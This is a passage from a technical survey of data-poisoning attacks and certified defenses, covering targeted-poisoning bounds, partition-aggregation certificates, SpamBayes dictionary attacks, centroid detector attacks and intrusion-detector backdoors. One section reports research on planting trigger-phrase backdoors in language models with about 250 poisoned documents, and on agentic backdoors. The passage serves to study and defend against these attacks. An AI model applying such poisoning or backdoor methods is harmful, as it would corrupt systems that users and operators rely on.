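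If the target is a rare kind, the adversary replaces every copy of it with a copy of the common kind. The filter now has no examples of the target. The labels of the other 99 kinds are no help, because every combination of labels is possible. The filter can only guess, and if coin tosses decided the true labels, it is wrong half the time. The rare kinds make up 9.9% of traffic, so the targeted error is 4.95%. In general it is

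(d − 1)η/2

or about dη/2. An untargeted adversary with the same budget can force an error of only 2η, or 0.2%, on the best definite rule.

In any one run, the targeted attack affects only one rare kind of message, so it raises the filter's average error by at most 0.1 percentage points, which would be hard to detect in a test on fresh traffic.

The calculation doesn't account for random variation in the sample. About half the time, a rare kind has more than 100 copies and the adversary can't replace them all. If the sample is large, giving each rare kind a probability slightly below η solves this. Hanneke and colleagues wanted a result for every sample size from 1/η upward, so they gave each rare kind a probability of η/2 and proved a weaker bound of dη/32, or 0.31% in the example.

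For large samples, the true figure is higher than 4.95%. Suppose each rare kind makes up 0.2% of traffic and so has about 200 copies. The adversary can't replace them all, but it can create a tie by relabeling half of them. The filter again has to guess, now on 19.8% of traffic, so the targeted error is 9.9%, or about dη. An untargeted adversary could create such a tie for only one of the 99 kinds.

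### Voting among separate learners

Hanneke and colleagues also proved that a learner can keep the targeted error to the order of dη. Their method splits the sample into about 7ηm parts of about 1/(7η) examples each, trains an ordinary learner on each part, and classifies every input by majority vote.

Each bad example lies in a single part, so the adversary can spoil at most about one seventh of the parts. The proof allows one sixth, because of rounding. If fewer than one sixth of the learners would have been wrong about the target without the attack, fewer than one third are wrong after it, and the majority is still right. The adversary can therefore succeed only on inputs that at least one sixth of the learners would get wrong anyway. Such inputs make up at most six times the average error of one learner. With 1/(7η) honest examples, a learner can achieve an average error of 7dη, so the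 targeted error is at most

6 · 7dη = 42dη

For d = 100 and η = 0.1%, the bound is 420%, which guarantees nothing. Each learner would have only 143 examples. To lower the bound to 5%, the adversary's share would have to fall to about 12 examples in a million.

Collecting more data doesn't improve the bound when the adversary's budget grows in proportion to the sample, because the parts stay the same size. More data helps if the budget grows more slowly than the sample. For that case, Gao and colleagues use √(mb) parts of √(m/b) examples. With m = 1 million examples and b = 100 replacements, there are 10,000 parts of 100 examples, and the adversary can spoil 1% of the parts. With 100 million examples and the same budget, there are 100,000 parts of 1,000 examples, and the adversary can spoil 0.1% of the parts. As the sample grows, the targeted error goes to zero.

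Gao and colleagues proved that a learner can have a targeted error close to 100% when the budget is a fixed fraction of the sample, however small. In their example, the inputs lie evenly around two parallel circles, one above the origin and one the same distance below it. The true rule is a plane through the origin that separates the circles. The adversary flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the diametrically opposite arc of the other circle. Another plane through the origin fits the altered data perfectly, so the data look like honest data for a different rule. A learner accurate enough to learn that rule will get the target wrong.

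With η = 0.1%, the two arcs can hold 0.067% of the inputs. The learner's average error is then only about 0.067%, but the adversary could have done the same to any input on either circle.

This does not contradict the bound of 42dη (12.6% here, since d = 3). The result of Gao and colleagues covers only learners whose error on honest data goes to zero as the sample grows, and the voting learner isn't one of them. Its parts have 143 examples each, and about nine in ten contain no flipped label. The voting learner withstands the attack because it never learns the boundary finely enough for such short arcs to matter, which also makes it somewhat less accurate on honest data.

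Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked nearest-neighbor classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network on real data. Methods with high ordinary accuracy tended to be more vulnerable. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, did not help.

### When honest labels conflict

The bounds of order dη assume that some rule in the class labels every honest input correctly. If honest labels conflict, for instance because users disagree about what counts as spam, a targeted adversary can do much more damage.

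In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with coin tosses. The learner sees m tosses and has to predict one more, whose result the adversary already knows. An obvious method is to predict heads if at least half of the tosses came up heads. But if the coin is nearly fair, the adversary needs to change only about √m tosses to give the wrong side the majority. The learner is then wrong almost every time, whereas a random guess would be right half the time. Hanneke and colleagues had already shown that every deterministic learner has this kind of weakness.

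The learner can protect itself with a random threshold. Suppose η is 0.1% and the learner picks a threshold between 47% and 53% at random. The adversary can shift the share of heads by only 0.1 percentage points, so it can control the prediction only if the threshold lies within 0.1 points of the honest share. The chance of that is about 3%. The drawback is that the learner sometimes predicts the less likely side of a slightly biased coin. A wider range for the threshold increases the error from these predictions and a narrower one helps the adversary, so the best compromise is a width on the order of √η.

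This works even if the adversary sees the threshold before acting, because the coin's bias was already fixed when the learner picked the threshold. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that, in general, a learner can be redesigned so that an adversary gains nothing from seeing the learner's random choices.

For a class of VC dimension d, the lowest targeted error a learner can guarantee exceeds the error of the best rule by on the order of √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and η = 0.1%, √(dη) is 32%, compared with 10% for dη.

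### Certificates for single predictions

Targeted error is still an average over honest traffic, because the formal model draws the target from that traffic. An exploit that never occurs in honest traffic has no weight in the average, so it could still succeed even if the targeted error were zero. Averages can also mislead when the target is an ordinary input. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, point out that researchers usually report success rates over randomly chosen targets, although some inputs are much easier to attack than others. They use a clean model to estimate which inputs are most vulnerable, so that defenders can protect those first.

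A vote among separate learners gives a figure for how much poisoning a particular prediction can withstand. Suppose 1,000 learners vote on a message, with 700 for "block" and 300 for "pass". Each bad example can change at most one vote, and each changed vote narrows the lead by two, so 199 bad examples cannot change the result, whatever they contain. This guarantee is called a certificate.

This works only if inserting one example does not move the others into different parts. The learner can ensure this by assigning each example to a part based only on that example's content.

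Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the method for neural networks in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. On MNIST (handwritten digits), they certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), they certified at least half against only nine. Photographs are harder to learn than digits, so each learner needs more examples, which leaves fewer learners to vote.

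Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggest that no defense can do fundamentally better than voting. They conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs k clean examples to get an input right, a training set of N examples can withstand only on the order of N/k bad ones. Voting achieves this, up to a constant factor, by splitting the training set into N/k parts of k examples. They proved the conjecture for several simple tasks, including pure memorization, where the label of one input reveals nothing about any other, as with the 99 rare kinds of message. If the conjecture holds, learners that need less data should give better certificates. By adding altered copies of the images to the training data, Wang and colleagues doubled the number of bad examples they could certify against on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, without losing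 accuracy.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificate also covers backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The certificate applies to an input with the trigger as it does to any other, because the attacker still has to change enough of the learners' votes on it. It doesn't help if the trigger would make the learners wrong even without poisoning.

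Counting votes is pessimistic because it assumes that one bad example is enough to change a learner's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses knowledge of the individual learners to calculate how many false labels they can withstand. In some cases, ten parts with this extra information gave stronger guarantees than a thousand parts without it. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting to networks of linked items, which are not independent of one another. The certificate still holds if each bad item can affect only one part. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends voting to text generation, and also bounds how many predictions in a batch an attacker can change with a single budget.

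All these certificates guarantee that poisoning did not change the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. For example, poisoning cannot change the output of a spam filter that passes every message, but that filter lets all spam through. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) shows how to certify that a prediction is correct, provided that the true rule belongs to the learner's hypothesis class.

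Suppose a filter trains on 1,000 messages and then has to classify a new one. The best-fitting rule that would block the message contradicts 3 training examples, while the best-fitting rule that would pass it contradicts 40. If the message should pass, the true rule contradicts at least 40 examples, all of which the adversary must have corrupted. "Block" is therefore correct unless the adversary corrupted at least 40 examples. A minimum-disagreement learner can find both numbers by training twice, each time with 1,001 extra copies of the new message, labeled "block" the first time and "pass" the second.

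An attacker can make the certificate for a chosen input worthless, but can't get a wrong answer certified without exceeding the stated budget. An operator could send uncertified inputs to a person.

Balcan and colleagues also determined which inputs a learner can certify. A learner can certify an input against a fraction η of bad examples, whichever ones the adversary picks, only if every rule that differs from the true one on at most 2η of the honest sample gives that input the same label. If one of these rules gives a different label, the adversary can relabel half of the examples on which it differs from the true rule, so that both rules fit the data equally well. For linear separators in nine dimensions, with inputs spread uniformly over a ball and 1% of the data poisoned, a learner with enough data can certify more than 80% of inputs. In the example with 99 rare kinds of message, a learner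 can't certify any rare kind against η = 0.1%, because a rule that is wrong about only one of them differs from the true rule on about 0.1% of the sample.

Exploits unlike anything in the training data are a problem for the same reason. If the class is flexible, some rules that fit the data will accept the exploit and others will reject it, so the learner has to abstain. Blum and Saless (2024) point out in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* that this can make the guarantee empty for very flexible classes. They propose a modified guarantee that can still be useful in such cases.

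### A number or a share

According to the lethal dose conjecture, the best defense withstands about one bad example in every k, where k is the number of clean examples needed to predict the chosen input correctly. The number of bad examples it withstands therefore grows with the training set. That number doesn't seem to grow for language models trained in the ordinary way.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share of the text fell from 0.0035% in the smallest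 models to 0.00016% in the largest.

A likely reason is that honest documents don't contain the trigger, so the model can't learn from them what should follow it. In the example with 99 rare kinds of message, the adversary had to replace every honest copy of the target, and the number of copies grew with the sample. If there are no honest copies, sample size matters much less. Likewise, an attacker needs a certain number of points to shift a centroid detector if no honest points arrive, but a certain share of the arriving points if they do.

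*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 161 runs, fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data. The number needed evidently depends on the behavior the attacker wants.

An attack's success also depends on the training that follows the poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), at poisoning rates of 0.01% and below, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the models' later stages of training. Lower rates in that study could also mean fewer poisoned documents, so the result doesn't show that the poisoned share of the data matters rather than the number of poisoned documents.

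The poisoned share of the training data is still the natural measure of poisoning when the concern is a model's average quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how much worse a language model predicts clean text as this share grows.

In principle, voting could protect a language model against 250 poisoned documents, but it would take at least 501 separately trained models, even if they all agreed. The largest models in the experiment trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments). Dividing these among 501 models gives each about 520 million. At the experiment's standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size.

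## What the bounds meant for working detectors

A designer can use the limit of ε/(1 + ε) to work out which noise rates no learner can withstand, but not to predict how a particular program will behave at a lower rate. At a noise rate of 1%, the best deterministic rule can keep its error to about 1%, yet Nelson made a popular spam filter unusable with the same share of bad messages.

### A spam filter and 101 messages

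The filter was SpamBayes, which people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. The Thunderbird mail program and two other filters, BogoFilter and SpamAssassin, used the same learning algorithm. It gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. (If the filter has seen a word only a few times, it moves the score toward 0.5.) To classify a message, SpamBayes combines the scores of at most 150 of its words, choosing those farthest from 0.5. It then labels the message spam, legitimate or "unsure".

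In Nelson's dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages containing long lists of ordinary words. The victim correctly marks them as spam, and when the filter retrains, the spam score of almost every word on the list goes up. Legitimate messages that use those words then start to look like spam to the filter. The attacker hopes the victim will lose patience, switch off the filter and see the attacker's advertisements.

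Nelson trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the email of the energy company Enron. He then added attack messages, retrained the filter and tested it on legitimate mail that it had not seen. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, the results were:

| Words in each attack message | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible word (simulated) | 96% |
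| The 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussions | 37% |
| The 25,000 most common words in Usenet discussions | 19% |
| An English dictionary of 98,568 words | 18% |

A minimum-disagreement learner would not have made this mistake. A rule can gain at most 101 agreements by fitting the 101 attack messages, whatever they contain. A rule that misclassified 37% of the 5,000 legitimate training messages would disagree with about 1,850 labels, so the learner would reject it. With enough data, the attack could add only about one percentage point to the learner's error.

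SpamBayes does not make that comparison, because it scores every word separately. A word that occurs in 10 of the 5,000 legitimate messages and in no spam has a score of 0.05. After 101 dictionary messages, the word occurs in 2% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, and its score is 0.90. A common word, found in half of legitimate mail and a fifth of spam, moves only from 0.29 to 0.30. But most messages contain some rare words, and the filter gives the most weight to words with extreme scores. The 101 messages can therefore outweigh the evidence from the original training messages on thousands of rare words at once.

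The noise rate is also much higher when measured in words instead of messages. With 204 attack messages, or 2% of the training set, the English dictionary attack contained seven times as many words as all the honest mail. Discarding very long messages would help a little, but an attacker can spread the dictionary over more messages.

These results don't contradict the theory, because the 1% guarantee requires a learner that minimizes disagreements and has plenty of data. A rule that gives each of 90,000 words its own weight has a VC dimension of about 90,000, so 10,000 messages are far too few for the guarantee. The attack was also more restricted than malicious noise allows, since every label was correct.

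Nelson's defense, called Reject On Negative Impact, tests how each new message affects the filter. It trains one filter with the message and one without, then compares their errors on mail with known labels. If the message causes unusually many errors, the defense discards it. The defense caught every dictionary-attack message. It also discarded about 3% of ordinary mail, and the filter then recognized 95% of legitimate messages instead of 98%. The extra training takes a lot of computing time, and the defense may discard the first examples of a new kind of spam because they don't resemble the old kinds.

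The defense works much less well against an attack on one chosen message. In Nelson's example, a company sends a customer spam containing words likely to appear in a competitor's bid, so that the customer will miss the bid. When the attacker guessed half of the words, 101 such messages got the target labeled spam or "unsure" more than 90% of the time. In a separate test, the defense discarded only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker guessed a tenth of the words, and 25% when it guessed them all. Such messages do little harm to the filtering of other mail, so a test on other mail misses most of them.

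### Four ways to resist a centroid attack

The bounds for the centroid detector are narrower in scope than the PAC results, but a designer who uses that detector can act on them because the formulas contain four quantities the designer can influence: the window size, the radius, the attacker's share of the training points, and the false-positive limit.

Suppose a site receives 100,000 honest requests a day, and the designer enlarges the window from 1,000 points to 100,000. An attacker who sends all the traffic then needs 17,900 requests instead of 179 to make the detector accept the WebDAV exploit (D = 0.179). But if honest traffic suddenly changes, an average-out detector with a window of n points needs about 2.3n new points to cover 90% of the distance to the new mean. That takes 33 minutes with the small window and more than two days with the large one, and the detector raises extra false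 alarms in the meantime.

A tighter radius puts every exploit farther outside the boundary. The nearest of the 20 exploits that Kloft and Laskov measured, the one against WebAdmin, lay 1.058 radii from the centre. If the designer reduces the radius by 5%, the displacement the attack needs rises from 0.058 to 0.114 radii, and the share of traffic it needs rises from 5.5% to 10.2%. The gain is this large because the exploit was so close to the boundary. A smaller radius also causes more false alarms. At one false alarm per thousand requests, the site already has 100 a day, and the increase would depend on how much honest traffic lies just inside the old boundary.

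A slow attack can succeed only if the attacker sends a large enough share of the traffic. For the WebDAV exploit, the attacker has to send more than about 17,900 requests a day, or roughly one every five seconds. At exactly that rate, the centre would approach the necessary position but never reach it. With 19,000 requests a day and a window of 100,000 requests, the attack would take nearly three days. If the attacker stopped, honest traffic would undo half of the displacement in about 17 hours.

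Kloft and Laskov thought the traffic requirement was not enough protection by itself because it is passive. A designer can make it active by limiting how many requests from any one source enter the training data. With a limit of 100 a day per address, the attacker needs 179 addresses. That would hinder a lone attacker but not someone who controls a network of hijacked computers.

The limit also removes honest data. If many employees of a large company share one address, the detector learns little from their requests and may start to reject them. Removing honest data also helps the attacker. If the limit cuts the honest training points from 100,000 to 60,000, the attacker needs only 10,740 requests a day, from 108 addresses.

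The false-positive limit stops the detector from updating when it rejects too much honest traffic. To estimate the rate reliably, Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, for example by 24 hours, and applying it only after a check. At 100,000 requests a day and a limit of 0.5%, the check would look for more than 500 false alarms, enough to make chance variation unimportant. A 24-hour delay keeps the detector a day behind. They also warn that a limit set too low will switch off updates almost permanently.

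A legitimate change in traffic also causes false positives. If a site introduces a new service, the detector may reject many of the new requests, exceed its false-positive limit and return to its old centre, where it will reject them again. Because it can't adapt to the new traffic, an operator has to decide whether the change is legitimate, which automatic retraining was meant to make unnecessary.

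Barreno and colleagues had described the underlying trade-off in 2006. The more a designer builds into a learner beforehand, the less an attacker can change it, but the less it can learn from honest data. The centroid bounds let a designer quantify that trade-off.

### Programs that write attack signatures

Learning theory also produced limits for programs that automatically generate signatures, the patterns many intrusion detectors use to identify known attacks. Researchers built these programs because exploits can appear very soon after someone discovers a vulnerability. Some look for one long string of bytes that all samples of an attack share, and others for many short ones.

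Earlier researchers had shown how to defeat particular signature generators. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) adapted results from learning theory to prove lower bounds on the number of mistakes that any pattern-extracting generator, existing or future, must make under common assumptions. The bounds also apply to programs that rely on other properties of an exploit, if the attacker can manipulate those properties.

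A designer can learn from such a result that better pattern extraction will not solve the problem, and that changing one of the assumptions is a better approach. Venkataraman and colleagues helped by working out conditions under which their lower bounds weaken.

### What experiments and simple models can show

Kloft and Laskov complained that the PAC results had no connection to the algorithms in use. They also argued that experiments alone can't establish security. An attacker can exploit any possible failure, including one too rare to show up in an experiment.

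The SpamBayes case partly supports both criticisms. Nothing in the PAC results suggested that this filter was especially weak. Nelson found the weakness by studying how the filter scores words. One successful attack was enough to prove the filter insecure, but his experiments could not prove that his defense was secure. It stopped every dictionary attack he tried, but an attack aimed at a single message got past it.

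Kloft and Laskov also discussed a defense, proposed by other researchers, that trains many small models on different parts of the data and discards inputs that some of them classify as abnormal. In tests, this filtered out small numbers of attacks that had entered the training data by accident. Kloft and Laskov pointed out that an attacker who knows the models can craft inputs that all of them classify as normal.

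The complaint about the PAC results is less convincing as a general claim. Venkataraman and colleagues applied results from learning theory to a family of programs that security researchers were building. Often no one had done the work of translating the results, which requires stating exactly what the attacker can change.

Kloft and Laskov's own model is also far simpler than a working system. Some of its simplifications favor the attacker, which is safer than favoring the defender. For example, a real attack point has to be a valid web request. To get close to the right position, the attacker can join pieces of recorded honest requests and hide them in a part of the request that the server ignores. The resulting request may be much longer than the honest average of 489 bytes, so a simple length check might catch it.

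Other simplifications, such as evenly spread attack points and a fixed honest mean, favor the defender, so a designer shouldn't treat a critical share of 15.2% as a safety limit.

Models of a single algorithm also leave out the rest of the system. SpamAssassin combines learning with hand-written rules. Nelson expected the dictionary attack to do less damage there, but a theorem about the learning component can't show how much less.

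### Bounds computed for one dataset

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) took an approach between general theorems and experiments. For a particular dataset and defense, they computed approximately how much damage any attack of a given size could do.

The defense first discards outliers and then trains a linear classifier on what remains, by minimizing the hinge loss. The attacker may add a number of bad examples equal to a share q of the clean ones, and all of them have to get past the outlier filter. For any classifier, let L be its average loss on the clean data and W the largest loss that a single permitted example can cause. With a few approximations, the loss after the worst possible attack is at most

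L + qW

This works because the defender picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the poisoned data. If some classifier has L = 0.05 and W = 1.5, then 3% of bad examples can raise its loss to at most 0.095, and the loss of the classifier the defender picks can't be higher. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate is at most 9.5%.

To find a low bound, the method repeatedly picks the permitted example that hurts the current classifier most, then adjusts the classifier to reduce the damage. The examples it picks also form an attack, so the designer gets both an upper limit on the damage and a demonstration of how much an attacker can achieve.

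Steinhardt and colleagues found that the damage from bad examples varied greatly between datasets. They first tested an idealized outlier filter that knew the true mean of each class. On two sets of images, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% bad examples. The certified limits on the error were 7% and 10%, respectively. On 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, an attack using 3% bad examples raised the error from 12% to 23%, and the certified limit was well above 23%. The reviews contained nearly 90,000 different words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review was favorable, which gave the attacker many ways to get bad examples past the filter.

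By the argument used for SpamBayes, a minimum-disagreement learner with enough data would have lost at most three percentage points on the reviews instead of eleven. But nobody knows how to compute a minimum-disagreement rule quickly. Steinhardt and colleagues tested a standard classifier, so their method, unlike the PAC results, gave designers a figure for a program they might use.

A real filter has to estimate the class means from data that may be poisoned. When Steinhardt and colleagues tested such a filter on the handwritten digits, 30% bad examples raised the error to 40%. The attack moved the estimated means, much as an attacker moves the centre of a centroid detector, and the filter then accepted examples it should have removed. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that the digits were safe with up to 5% bad examples.

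The method was intended for comparing defenses at the design stage. It needs clean data, which the operator of a deployed system may not have. It also assumes that the loss is convex, so it does not cover neural networks.

Later researchers removed some of these restrictions. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers neural networks by tracking, through every step of training, the range within which poisoning could move the model's parameters. The resulting guarantees are valid, but the range can grow so wide that they become useless. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, dealt with attackers who watch a model learn and adapt their poison as they go. Most earlier certificates had assumed that the attacker alters the data once, before training. (Kloft and Laskov's bounds already allowed for an adaptive attacker, but only for one very simple detector.)

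In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who change only labels to get one chosen input misclassified. They proved that determining exactly how many label changes a dataset can withstand is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers, so they computed upper and lower bounds for many public datasets instead.

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) produced the first exact certificates for the ordinary step-by-step training that neural networks use. They wrote the attack, the training and the final test as one optimization problem. So far the method works only for linear models and very small datasets. On an artificial set of 100 training examples, an hour of computing was enough to find the worst attack for up to five false labels,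 but not for six. On such small datasets, the faster methods could not rule out an accuracy of zero. The exact certificates also hold only for one fixed starting point and order of the training examples.

### Retrained intrusion detectors in 2026

Modern intrusion detectors train on much larger datasets, and recent work on poisoning them is mostly experimental. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that learns new types of attack in stages. A network trained only on the newest data tends to forget what it learned before, so the detector keeps a buffer of old examples and mixes them into each new round of training.

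The data came from a public benchmark of about 1.1 million network connections, covering harmless traffic and seven types of attack. With a buffer that held 1% of the old training examples, the detector classified 99.5% of connections correctly after four stages. When Ariffin and colleagues gave every example in the buffer a false label, accuracy fell to 0.53%.

The 1% is the size of the buffer relative to the old data, not the noise rate, and every label in the buffer was false. In the last stage, the detector trained on about 6,800 examples from the buffer and 3,545 new ones. Roughly two thirds of its training data therefore had false labels, a rate that no PAC guarantee covers. For the older types of traffic, including harmless traffic, the detector had no correct labels. The attack did about as much damage as deleting the buffer. A detector with no buffer scored 0.52%, the share of test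 connections that belong to the two types learned last.

Ariffin and colleagues also tested a backdoor, in which the attacker adds an unusual timing pattern to stored examples and labels them harmless. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but the detector then accepted 95% to 100% of attacks with the same timing. An operator who watched only the accuracy figure would probably not have noticed the backdoor.

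In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in similar detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one example in 100,000. Performance on clean inputs hardly changed. To find such backdoors, Spelter and colleagues look for the features that activate them and compare the detector's behavior with that of a second model distilled from it.

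How a detector retrains also affects which bounds are relevant. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that earlier poisoning studies in this field focused on detectors that update continuously. Many industrial operators instead rebuild their models periodically from selected archive records. An attacker then has to get bad data into the archive and past whoever selects the records, and can't track the detector's position from one input to the next.

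The attacks on the replay buffer required permission to change stored data. Kloft and Laskov's upper bound of ν/(1 − ν) assumes the attacker can only add new data, so it gives no guarantee when stored examples are not secure.
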